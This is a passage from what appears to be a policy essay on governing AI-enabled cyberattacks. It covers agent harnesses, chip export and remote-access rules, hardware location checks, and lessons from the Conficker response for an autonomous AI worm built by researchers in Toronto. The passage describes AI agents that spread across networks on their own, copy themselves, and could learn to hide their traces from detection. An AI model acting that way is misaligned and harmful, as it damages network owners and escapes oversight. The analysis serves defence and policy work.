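A sceptic could accept all these results and still think that governments should concentrate on models. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the best-known examples of gains from the system around a model, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Singer and colleagues briefly tried DeepSeek and Llama 3 models in the older attack systems and found that the models couldn't follow instructions or issue commands correctly. The choice of model also made a large difference in AISI's tests. With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in a 32-step attack rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6, released about 18 months later.

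Goemans and colleagues reply that the model can limit what is possible at the frontier while harnesses still let more people do something dangerous. Results from the Incalmo harness partly support this. It succeeded in most of its test networks even with Claude Haiku 3.5, a small and fairly old model, and a weaker model with the harness did far better than a stronger one without it.

Some limits remain with any harness, such as the faulty code that held back the Toronto worm. A harness can help with missing facts, lost notes and poor planning, and let the model try again, but it can do little for a model that rarely writes a working command.

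The case for regulating models is still good, but regulators should change how they judge them. Developers' tests should include the best public harnesses, and regulators shouldn't treat a low score in a basic harness as evidence of safety.

### Too many harnesses to test

There are thousands of agent harnesses, and people change them daily. Testing ten models in a thousand harnesses at three budgets would mean 30,000 combinations, which no institute could manage. Goemans and colleagues answer that most systems built on AI models, such as language-learning apps and customer-service agents, add little to what the model can already do. Testers could skip these and test the few that improve performance substantially, especially in coding and cybersecurity.

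Picking those few is hard because a harness can do well on one kind of test and poorly on another. Incalmo was by far the best system on its own test networks but found nothing on the real one. ARTEMIS looked unremarkable on short puzzles but beat most of the professionals on the university's network. An institute that chose harnesses by their scores on a popular benchmark could therefore miss the most dangerous one. It would do better to use several kinds of task and to give its own engineers a fixed period to build the strongest harness they could.

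Copying makes harnesses difficult to withdraw but somewhat easier to test. If a hundred projects use the same planning software, testers can learn something about the rest from the result for one. That result doesn't guarantee the others are safe, since changing two settings was enough to triple OpenAI's score. Developers can't rely on forecasts instead. Goemans and colleagues think developers can predict the effect of extra computing power fairly well, because it tends to follow a regular pattern, but see less hope of predicting what a new harness will add.

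A duty to test would be hard on people who write free software. A student who publishes a better memory system for agents can't know every model people will connect to it, and may stop publishing if the law requires a security assessment first. Large companies could afford the assessment and would face less competition. Someone who wrote a harness for criminals would ignore the rule.

Goemans and colleagues would place some responsibility on a system's provider only if the system is much more capable than the model inside it. A business that sells an agent for testing network security would be an obvious candidate for this responsibility, because it has customers, revenue and staff who understand attacks. Volunteers could have a lighter task, such as giving security researchers a way to contact them and describing what each major version changes. A public institute would have to pay to test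 their software. In the invented plan above, the 200 attempts with the small model cost $200, so running the models need not be the main expense. Most of the money would go on engineers, realistic test networks and precautions to keep an attack system from getting out.

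## Controls on chips and cloud computing

Models and new harnesses can spread as free downloads, but both need chips to run. Chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the best ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* therefore argues that governments should move much of AI governance from models to hardware.

Gomes compares published weights to encryption software. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed, because people could copy the code. Governments have had more success with physical goods, which they can count and trace. A government that wants to set conditions on the use of AI chips also has few companies to deal with, since Nvidia designs most of the leading ones and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them.

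### Export licences and the November 2026 rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of advanced AI chips. Before shipping a chip, an exporter has to work out whether it needs a licence, which depends on the chip, where it is going, who will use it and for what. If a licence is needed, BIS can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. The rules still apply after the chip leaves the United States, so a company in Malaysia that sells it on may need a licence too.

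For years these rules covered buying chips but not renting them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that export law did not apply to cloud computing. A supplier needed a licence to send chips to a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia, as BIS (2026) confirmed in May, but the company could rent identical chips from another firm's data centre nearby.

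A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose parent company is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

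"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The limit is therefore equal to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Data centres that share their work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work between two linked sites.

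The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. US-based companies are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the rule. China's commerce ministry has warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

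BIS used the same rule to remove an export control on model weights. The government had never enforced the control, which dated from January 2025 and would have exempted published weights.

### Identity checks and monitoring by cloud companies

A cloud company that rents out chips can ask for identification when a customer opens an account, and find out who owns a business customer. While the chips are running, it can see how many the customer is using, for how long, and how much data moves in and out, but it does not normally see what the customer's model writes. If the usage looks like an undeclared training run or an attack on other computers, the company can demand an explanation, tell the authorities or switch the machines off.

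In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report any who trained powerful models. It had not finalised the proposal a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. Some export licences now require identity checks. For sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires checks on customers' identities, to prevent unauthorised remote use, and a list of the remote users. The November rule encourages similar checks, because a data centre needs to know where its customers' parent companies are based.

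Such checks work best on customers who need hundreds of chips for months, but the Toronto worm's model fits on one. An attacker could rent a suitable GPU for a few dollars an hour with a stolen bank card, or use a hijacked account. The cloud company might still notice the attack itself. Many cloud companies already look for hijacked machines that are mining cryptocurrency, which, like the worm, keeps chips busy around the clock. A company could also find and disconnect any machines in its data centre that a worm had captured.

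Some online marketplaces also let people rent out their spare chips to strangers. In a Cambridge master's dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) considers these marketplaces unlikely to adopt identity checks, because their customers value privacy and could easily go elsewhere.

### Chips that report their location or use

Timing a chip's replies to a server can help to prove where the chip is. The manufacturer gives the chip a secret key that nobody should be able to extract. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number and measures how long the chip takes to sign it with the key and return it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means that the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't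 make it seem closer. Such a reply to a server in Singapore would therefore rule out Beijing, which is more than 4,000 kilometres away.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, could make location checks a condition of export. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip. Periodic audits of the buyer's site would count, so the mechanism does not have to be part of the chip. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that a buyer who knows an audit is coming could move the evidence first. This concern is reasonable, and inspectors could address it by arriving at short notice.

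The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law as of 9 December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. The bill includes the Chip Security Act, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days. The bill still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

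Other proposed features would show how someone is using a chip. Gomes favours a design called FlexHEG, which puts the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks its work. For example, the second processor could confirm that a training run used less than a certain amount of computing without revealing the model or the data. FlexHEG's designers accept that early versions may have to give up some security to support more sophisticated rules.

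A simpler version already exists in many processors, which have a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read and can sign a statement of which program is running there. But most of these sealed areas are in general-purpose processors, and in one set of tests GPUs ran language models about 12 times as fast as those processors did. Gomes also cites a research system that moves a sealed program between machines in 0.7 seconds without letting anyone make a second copy, but that figure is for programs with up to 16 kilobytes of working data. A 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, over 800,000 times as much.

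Gomes proposes three initial rules. Chips would keep a signed record of any training run above a set size, the most capable models would run only as registered copies on approved chips, and each chip would have to check in regularly or lose some of its functions. Chips without an internet connection could use a temporary licence that the owner renews periodically.

| Mechanism | Status on 9 December 2026 | Who has to act |
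|---|---|---|
| Licences to export chips | In force | Exporters and resellers |
| Licences for data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026 | Chip suppliers and data centres |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | A condition of some export licences; wider US duty proposed in 2024 | Cloud companies and data centres |
| Location checks or audits | In the US defence bill, awaiting final votes | Exporters, chipmakers and buyers |
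| Proof of how someone uses a chip | Research and proposals | Chipmakers |

### Stolen computers, gaming cards and old devices

If the Toronto worm captured a GPU at a university in Manchester, none of the controls in force would help. The university bought the chip legally, so the exporter's licence is in order. A location check would confirm that the chip is in Manchester. The university owns the machine, so no cloud company is monitoring it.

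Consumer graphics cards are even harder to control. US rules restrict exports of Nvidia's fastest gaming cards to China, but anyone in Canada or France can buy one in a shop. Export rules do not cover TV boxes, and two million of them would reach only about a twentieth of the limit in the November rule, according to an estimate reported by 量子位.

Gomes accepts that older chips without the new features will stay in use for years. He compares the transition to the phasing out of leaded petrol and ozone-depleting gases, where governments set stricter standards for new products and waited for the old ones to disappear. The comparison works for companies that train leading models, because they need thousands of the newest chips. It works less well for worms, which can run on a GPU from 2022. Removing half the leaded petrol removes about half the pollution, but a worm can keep going as long as it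 finds enough vulnerable machines.

Gomes's three starting rules would not stop a worm even on new chips, because he designed them to make large-scale computing visible without restricting how people use models. The rule about registered copies is hard to reconcile with open weights, since anyone can load a downloaded file onto a chip that doesn't check. He also suggests limiting how much computing a chip will do for unverified programs. To stop the Toronto worm, that limit would have to be lower than the output of one GPU, so every hospital, student and video-game player with a similar chip would need approval to use its full capacity.

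### Training the next model and running the last one

Hardware controls have more effect on training, which takes far more computing. By the estimate given earlier, a 27-billion-parameter model might take 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 760 of them would need:

5.8 × 10^24 ÷ (760 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.9 × 10^7 seconds, or about 220 days

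A Chinese developer could therefore train this model in about seven months on rented chips, even if the data centre stayed within the November limit. A model that needed ten times as much computing would take about six years. The rule is a serious obstacle to training the largest models, but a much smaller one to training models that can run on a single GPU.

Running the 27-billion-parameter model takes far less computing than training it. If a worm needed 200 answers of 500 tokens each to attack one machine, generating them would take about 5.4 × 10^15 operations, roughly a billionth of the computing used in training. Reading long prompts could multiply this many times, but one GPU would still be enough, so the rule does little to stop people from running models that are already public.

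Early reports suggest that the November rule may delay some new models. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas Nvidia chips. This forecast assumes the worst case, and Moonshot has reason to emphasise the harm.

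If the forecast is right, the delay could matter to defenders, because Moonshot leads the open-weight developers. But Amazon is only about three months behind Moonshot and can buy as many advanced chips as it can afford. If American companies keep publishing weights at the same pace, attackers might wait only about three months longer for a model as good as Moonshot's next one, instead of six months or more.

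Better training methods also reduce the effect of chip limits over time. Kembery cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 13 months. At that rate, a developer that lost half its chips could reach its original target about eight months late.

### A 2024 forecast of five ways round

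Kembery anticipated problems like these in a July 2024 dissertation. The dissertation argued that policymakers had come to rely on a "Big Compute" picture of AI, in which powerful models need large, expensive data centres that regulators can easily find. It forecast that five developments would make this picture less accurate.

| Route | What Kembery expected in 2024 | What had happened by December 2026 |
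|---|---|---|
| Small models | Dangerous abilities in models cheap enough to escape compute thresholds | Largely happened: a 27-billion-parameter model copied itself in a third of Palisade's attempts |
| Hidden models | Models below the reporting thresholds, unreported by their developers or based in another country | Partly happened: many capable models are below the thresholds or come from abroad |
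| Augmented models | Large gains from better prompts, tools and retraining | Happened: changing the harness alone greatly improved results in several security tests |
| Decentralised computing | Training and running models on scattered machines | Partly happened, on a small scale |
| Open-weight models | Published models close to the best closed ones | Happened: the gap in general ability was about three months |

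Kembery was cautious about decentralised computing, noting that one well-known marketplace offered only 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips. A few months later, the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines on three continents. It used a trillion tokens, which implies about 6 × 10^22 operations, or a hundredth of the estimate for the 27-billion-parameter model. In late 2026 the leading developers still relied on large data centres, so chip controls could still affect them.

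The evidence on hidden models is the least certain, because nobody can count models that developers keep secret. Kembery also cites a projection that implies someone could train a model like Microsoft's small Phi-3 for about $83 in 2029. If training becomes that cheap, export licences will have little effect on who can make small models.

### Privacy, political misuse and dependence

A chip that reports how people use it could threaten the privacy that leads hospitals and lawyers to run their own models. FlexHEG is meant to avoid this by reporting only general facts, such as whether a training run stayed below a limit. But owners would have to trust that nobody had changed what the chip reports, and the chip's rules are designed to be easy to update.

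Governments could also use these controls for other purposes. Gomes cites a warning by the researcher Jai Vipra that a state could monitor or shut down any computing it found inconvenient, including the work of companies that compete with those it favours. Access to chips already depends partly on diplomacy. In a rule that took effect on 10 July, BIS (2026) let the United Arab Emirates' government and approved companies there obtain advanced chips without a licence, in line with a US-UAE cooperation agreement. Four months later, BIS added a licence requirement for several countries, including Brazil and Singapore.

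The November rule's exemption for American companies could also make those five countries more dependent on the US. A Brazilian company's data centre needs licensed chips, but an American competitor can install the same chips in Brazil without a licence. Gomes notes that even American allies could be reluctant to accept chips that a foreign government can switch off. Countries that cannot make their own chips may be even more reluctant.

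Gomes proposes several safeguards:

- Several governments or institutions would have to approve any order to slow or disable chips, using digital signatures.
- A tamper-evident public log would record every such action, and independent auditors would check it.
- The rules would expire unless governments renewed them.
- Civil-society groups would have seats on the supervising body and could challenge its decisions.
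- Chipmakers would use open standards for verification, so that no single company controlled it.

He would also have regional bodies, such as the African Union or the South American trade bloc Mercosur, carry out checks in their own regions.

These safeguards would make hardware controls fairer, but the United States has little reason to share a power it can already use alone. Gomes argues that manufacturers would prefer one international standard to many national ones, and might add the features in return for permission to sell in more countries. This would work only if buyers trusted the features. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that they could, and argued that an off switch would help hackers. A criminal who found a flaw in such a switch might be able to disable thousands of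 chips at once, and if the flaw was in the hardware, the manufacturer might have to replace the chips.

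## Joint action by researchers, security teams, industry and governments

Chip controls would do little about a worm already running on other people's computers. Software makers, network owners, internet companies and the police would have to act together to stop it. Many of them did so against Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers starting in November 2008.

### The Conficker Working Group

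Four weeks before the Conficker worm appeared, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited, but by one estimate 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. The worm joined the computers it infected into a botnet. Each computer used the same formula to generate 250 internet addresses a day and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could run the formula too, and had to register only one of those addresses to send instructions to any computer that reached it.

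Researchers worked out the formula, so they could calculate each day's addresses in advance and register them first. The infected computers would then contact the researchers' servers and reveal their locations. The security company FireEye had tried this against another botnet, Srizbi, in late 2008. It kept the criminals out for about two weeks, but the criminals regained control when FireEye could not afford to continue.

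The effort against Conficker nearly ended the same way. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how a single firm, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 addresses a day at its own expense until January 2009, when it asked ICANN for help. ICANN, where Piscitello worked on security, is the non-profit that coordinates internet names. On 3 February it met Microsoft, the FBI, security researchers and the companies that run address endings such as .com and .org, known as registries, and they agreed to share the work.

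Each participant controlled something the others needed. Microsoft could patch Windows and distribute a cleaning tool, and it offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author. Researchers analyzed the worm's code and produced the daily lists of addresses, which the registries blocked. ICANN waived the fees and found the right contacts abroad. Georgia Tech, a university, stored the data on infected computers because competing companies regarded it as neutral. China's registry quickly agreed to block addresses ending in .cn, although sharing data between China and the United States later caused disputes.

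The worm's author was evidently watching the group. A new version, released in late February, was set to generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, using the domain endings of more than 100 countries. Each infected computer would try 500 of these addresses, or 1 per cent. If a million computers each chose at random, about 10,000 would reach any single address that the group had missed. The group had less than three weeks to organise the blocking. Most registries cooperated, but some wanted a court order first, and Piscitello notes that even a day's delay matters when the list changes daily.

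### What the group did and did not achieve

All the addresses were blocked on 1 April, and nothing happened. But the new version also let infected computers pass instructions directly to one another. A week later the malware's author used this route to install fake antivirus software designed to frighten people into paying for it.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 members. Nearly all of them thought they had succeeded in preventing the botnet's author from controlling it. But they were judging their own work, and the fake antivirus software shows that the author still controlled some of the computers. The author may also have lost interest or been scared off by the publicity. The group's case for success is strongest for the older versions, which were on millions of computers and depended mainly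 on the addresses the group was blocking. Even with these versions, it missed two or three addresses in March, which let the author upgrade more computers to the new version.

The clean-up of Conficker failed. A year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million computers still had its older versions. The group could not make anyone remove it, and had no systematic way to reach the internet providers that could have identified the computers' owners. No one had publicly identified the worm's author when the study came out.

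Members had mixed feelings about working without a formal structure. The lack of one helped rivals cooperate, but one member told the Rendon Group that "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Most were volunteers with other jobs, and many were exhausted within months. One member thought another botnet, Zeus, had grown so large because everybody was busy with Conficker. The US government received information from the group but gave little back, and its cyber response team joined the mailing list only in mid-March, almost four months after the worm appeared.

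The study recommends a paid staff of two or three people, an agreed way of making decisions and an official route for warning the government. It also advises future groups to set up specialist teams early and prepare for a long campaign. Piscitello also concludes that goodwill and personal contacts are not enough, but warns that a purely formal system would exclude some useful people. ICANN made one lasting change by creating a fast procedure that lets registries depart from their contracts in a security emergency.

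### Would the same approach work on an AI worm?

The group's main method would not work against a worm like the one built in Toronto. That worm chooses its next step on the machines it has captured, without instructions from its author, so there is no list of addresses to block. Studying a captured copy would also reveal less than it did with Conficker, whose code contained the formula for its future behaviour, because nobody can read a list of future attacks from a language model's weights.

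Researchers could still run a captured copy on an isolated network, see what it tends to try, and share their findings with everyone else. Like the Conficker group, they would need a trusted place to pool data, specialists who already know one another and up-to-date contacts in other countries. In the Toronto design, copies on weaker devices have to send their requests to a captured machine with a GPU, so a company that blocked those connections would leave the weaker copies without a model. But the company could do this only on its own network, and the worm might find another GPU.

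Timing is a bigger problem. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its small test network. The Conficker group held its founding meeting 74 days after Conficker appeared. Conficker's author needed weeks to respond to each countermeasure, but an AI worm can change its approach after one failed attempt. Responders therefore need to have their arrangements in place before an AI worm appears.

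### What the Toronto team asks for

Guan and colleagues want evaluators to include the harness in their tests and to examine open-weight models as thoroughly as closed ones. They ask security teams to look for the behaviour of autonomous agents, install patches faster and restrict movement within networks. They also want industry and governments to plan for models that run outside any vendor's control.

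The request to policymakers is only a few lines long and does not name anyone to lead the work. The table shows who could contribute what.

| Actor | Information it holds | Action it can take | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluators | Which models and harnesses can carry out attacks | Warn defenders before publishing results | Attackers can use the results too |
| Model developers | Details of training and testing | Give defenders early access to new models | Competitors may release sooner |
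| Software makers | Reports of flaws in their products | Issue patches | Owners may not install them, and old products lose support |
| Company security teams | Activity on their own networks | Disconnect machines and share warning signs | Fear of lawsuits, bad publicity and lost business |
| Internet and cloud companies | Customers' identities and traffic patterns | Warn customers or cut off infected machines | Privacy law, cost and unhappy customers |
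| National cyber agencies | Reports from many industries, and secret intelligence | Issue warnings and coordinate the response | Secrecy rules and limited power over private owners |
| Police | Evidence about suspects | Arrest the person who released the worm | Suspects in countries that will not cooperate |

No group's work is enough by itself. A cloud company might see a hijacked GPU running around the clock without knowing why, while a security team at one of its customers has a copy of the worm responsible but cannot see the other victims.

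### Detection, patching and separate networks

Traditional antivirus software looks for code that researchers have seen before, while behavioural detection looks for suspicious activity, such as a receptionist's computer suddenly trying to log in to every server. Guan and colleagues found that their worm, which had no means of hiding, left consistent traces, including repeated use of the same stolen passwords on different machines. They warn that an attacker could use the same model to work out how to hide these traces.

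Companies' own AI agents will complicate detection. An agent that maintains servers may also run unusual commands in the middle of the night and set off false alarms, and a security team that receives too many of these will start to ignore them. Security companies need realistic examples to tune their products. The Toronto team has promised to publish its test network, though not the worm, and governments could pay for more test networks like it.

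Patching has become faster, but probably not fast enough. GovAI cites data from 2008 to 2014 in which half of users took around 100 days to install a patch. In 2021, when attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software, owners patched more than 92 per cent of servers within 23 days. Even in that well-publicised emergency, thousands of servers remained vulnerable for over three weeks.

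Some owners have good reasons to delay patching. A hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before it changes the software on a scanner, and a faulty patch could interrupt treatment. Conficker infected computers connected to medical equipment, and USB drives reinfected some of them after technicians had removed the worm. Guan and colleagues want tools that automatically check whether a patch works, along with forecasts of when patches will arrive. An operator could then compare the expected wait with how fast a worm is spreading and decide whether to disconnect a machine in the meantime.

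Dividing a network into segments helps even when no patch exists. A stricter approach, zero trust, checks every request for access, even from a machine already inside the network. Both take money and staff time, and part of the benefit goes to other organisations that the worm would otherwise have reached. This gives governments a reason to require hospitals and utilities to divide their networks, or to help pay for it. EU law already requires such organisations to manage their cyber risks but leaves most of the design to them.

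### How the Toronto team handled its own findings

When researchers find a software flaw, they usually tell the manufacturer privately and give it time to prepare a patch before they publish. There was no single manufacturer to tell about the worm, so Guan and colleagues consulted several offices at their university and informed several Canadian government bodies before releasing the paper. They say these conversations influenced how they contained the worm, what they published and who could have access to it. They also invited other governments to contact them.

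The team left out the design of the worm's reasoning process and the tools in its harness. The university was setting up a process for vetted researchers to request the code for defensive work. This is a compromise, because outsiders need access to fully check the results, but every additional copy of the code could be stolen.

This test of coordination went reasonably well, but it was an easy one because a single team held all the dangerous material and could take as long as it needed. Even so, the researchers found that this kind of work needed new procedures. They now want independent experts to review containment plans separately from the science, with minimum standards for isolation, monitoring and emergency shutdown. They suggest borrowing from biology, where reviewers have experience with research that could also cause harm. Another laboratory could currently make quite different choices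 about what to publish.

### Who could coordinate the work now

Several organisations that did not exist in 2009 could take on parts of the Conficker group's job. The US cyber agency CISA has kept a public list of flaws under active attack since 2021, and civilian federal agencies must fix each one by a deadline. Private companies can use the list to decide what to patch first, but do not have to. In January 2025, after two practice exercises with companies and foreign partners, CISA also published a guide to voluntarily sharing information about AI-related security incidents.

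Members of the Conficker group worried that competition law might prevent rivals from working together. A 2015 US law now protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats under its terms. Congress let the law lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before renewing it temporarily, so companies cannot be sure this protection will continue.

Industries also have information-sharing centres, which pass warnings between member companies. The information-technology industry's centre was a member of the Conficker group. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan proposed a similar centre for AI. Such centres work best for companies with security staff who can act on a warning, and their warnings do not reach the owner of an old TV box.

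The main body for cooperation among AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Some members publish open-weight models, but the Chinese companies that led the field in late 2026 did not sign the agreement. A warning about a model from Moonshot or Z.ai might therefore have to go through another channel.

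Government AI institutes have cooperated mostly on testing. The United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and others formed an international network in November 2024, of which China is not a member. In July 2025 the network's members completed a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which included cybersecurity tasks. Joint testing helps the institutes produce comparable results, but it does not give them the power to disconnect a machine or order a patch.

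The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could fill part of that gap. If a worm ran on a Chinese model and spread from captured American servers, each government would hold information the other needed. The channel is too new to have a track record. The response to Conficker is somewhat encouraging because China's registry acted faster than many others, but the later disputes over data suggest that the two countries may find it easier to agree on a specific task than to share information.

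### What a large attack could cost

The potential losses would justify considerable preparation. GovAI estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage in 2017, and that NotPetya, a worm Russia used against Ukraine the same year, caused about $10 billion. Both could have done much more damage, but WannaCry's kill switch stopped most of it after about seven hours, and NotPetya's designers had aimed their worm at one country. GovAI takes roughly $150 billion as an upper limit for a similar attack today.

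GovAI surveyed experts, as well as forecasters with strong track records, about elite exploits, which can take over widely used software without any action by the victim. The table gives each group's median estimates for 2026.

| Estimate | Group | No further AI progress | With widespread elite exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion | Experts | About 12% | 41% |
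| Chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion | Forecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms | Forecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

These figures are very uncertain. Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, and GovAI itself considers the estimates of damage without further AI progress implausibly high, because past attacks imply only about $1 billion a year. Its own modelling suggests elite exploits would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The study also leaves out worms that can change their own code after release, so it does not estimate the damage from the Toronto type. Yet even an extra $1 billion a year is far more than the cost of the few salaries the Conficker group lacked.

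GovAI recommends that AI companies test whether their models can develop elite exploits and plan safeguards in case they can. It also asked respondents about giving vetted defenders a four-month head start before a model's weights became public. Most expected this to reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months would be enough. Anthropic has tried a version of early access with Project Glasswing, which initially limited access to its Mythos model to about 150 vetted organisations.

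A head start would be most useful if defenders could also get patches installed. GovAI expects AI to speed up finding flaws and writing patches much more than installing the patches. It therefore thinks a more capable public model would increase the danger for between two weeks and three months. After six to twelve months, defenders might begin to benefit, as software that developers had checked with AI replaced older versions.

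### Preparing for attacks that succeed

Some attacks will succeed no matter what governments and companies do. Goemans and colleagues therefore want to supplement the rules for models and companies with societal resilience, meaning measures that help people cope with harm and recover from it. For a worm, these could include backups it cannot reach and a way for hospitals to keep treating patients without their computers.

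NotPetya came close to wiping all of the shipping company Maersk's data, but one important backup server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline. A company that deliberately keeps a backup offline does not have to rely on such luck. However, backups do not undo the theft of private data, and restoring thousands of machines takes time.

Resilience can also mean controlling a physical item that an attacker needs. Someone who used AI to design a dangerous virus would still have to make it, and might order the DNA from a commercial supplier. Suppliers can compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Goemans and colleagues cite the AI Action Plan, which requires federally funded researchers in the United States to use suppliers that screen orders. Like a device security rule, the check works whichever model the customer used. But the requirement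 does not cover other buyers, and a malicious customer would look for a supplier that does not screen.

A computer worm has no equivalent supplier, because it runs on hardware it has hijacked. The closest substitute is to make that hardware harder to hijack, which is again the job of device makers and network owners.

### When everyone is responsible

This cooperation may leave nobody accountable. If a worm shuts down a hospital, the software maker can blame the hospital for not installing a patch, the hospital can blame its budget, and the cyber agency can point out that it sent a warning. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that rules for individual organisations work poorly when responsibility is fragmented.

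When the Conficker group missed addresses in March 2009, it had little means of holding a volunteer to account. It also shut down a few legitimate websites by mistake and restored them promptly, but no regulator oversaw its decisions. President Obama complained that May about the federal government's "disorganized response to Conficker" and said that no single official was in charge of cybersecurity policy. The United States has since created CISA and a national cyber director, but neither can give orders to a hospital in Germany or a model developer in China.

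Cooperation would be clearer if each task had one named organisation responsible for it and a deadline, both set before an attack. The software maker would produce the patch, the network's owner would install it, and the cyber agency would warn people who might not know they were at risk. A public record of what each organisation had done would make it harder for them to shift the blame afterwards.

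Someone would still have to maintain the list and follow up with the people on it. Members of the Conficker group disagreed about whether government should do this, and several feared that American leadership would politicise cooperation with other countries. Governments could instead fund a small permanent staff at a neutral institution, the role Georgia Tech played for the Conficker data, and leave technical decisions to specialists. The Conficker group could see millions of infected computers but had no reliable way to get them cleaned, so the staff would need authority to contact internet providers and cyber agencies directly.
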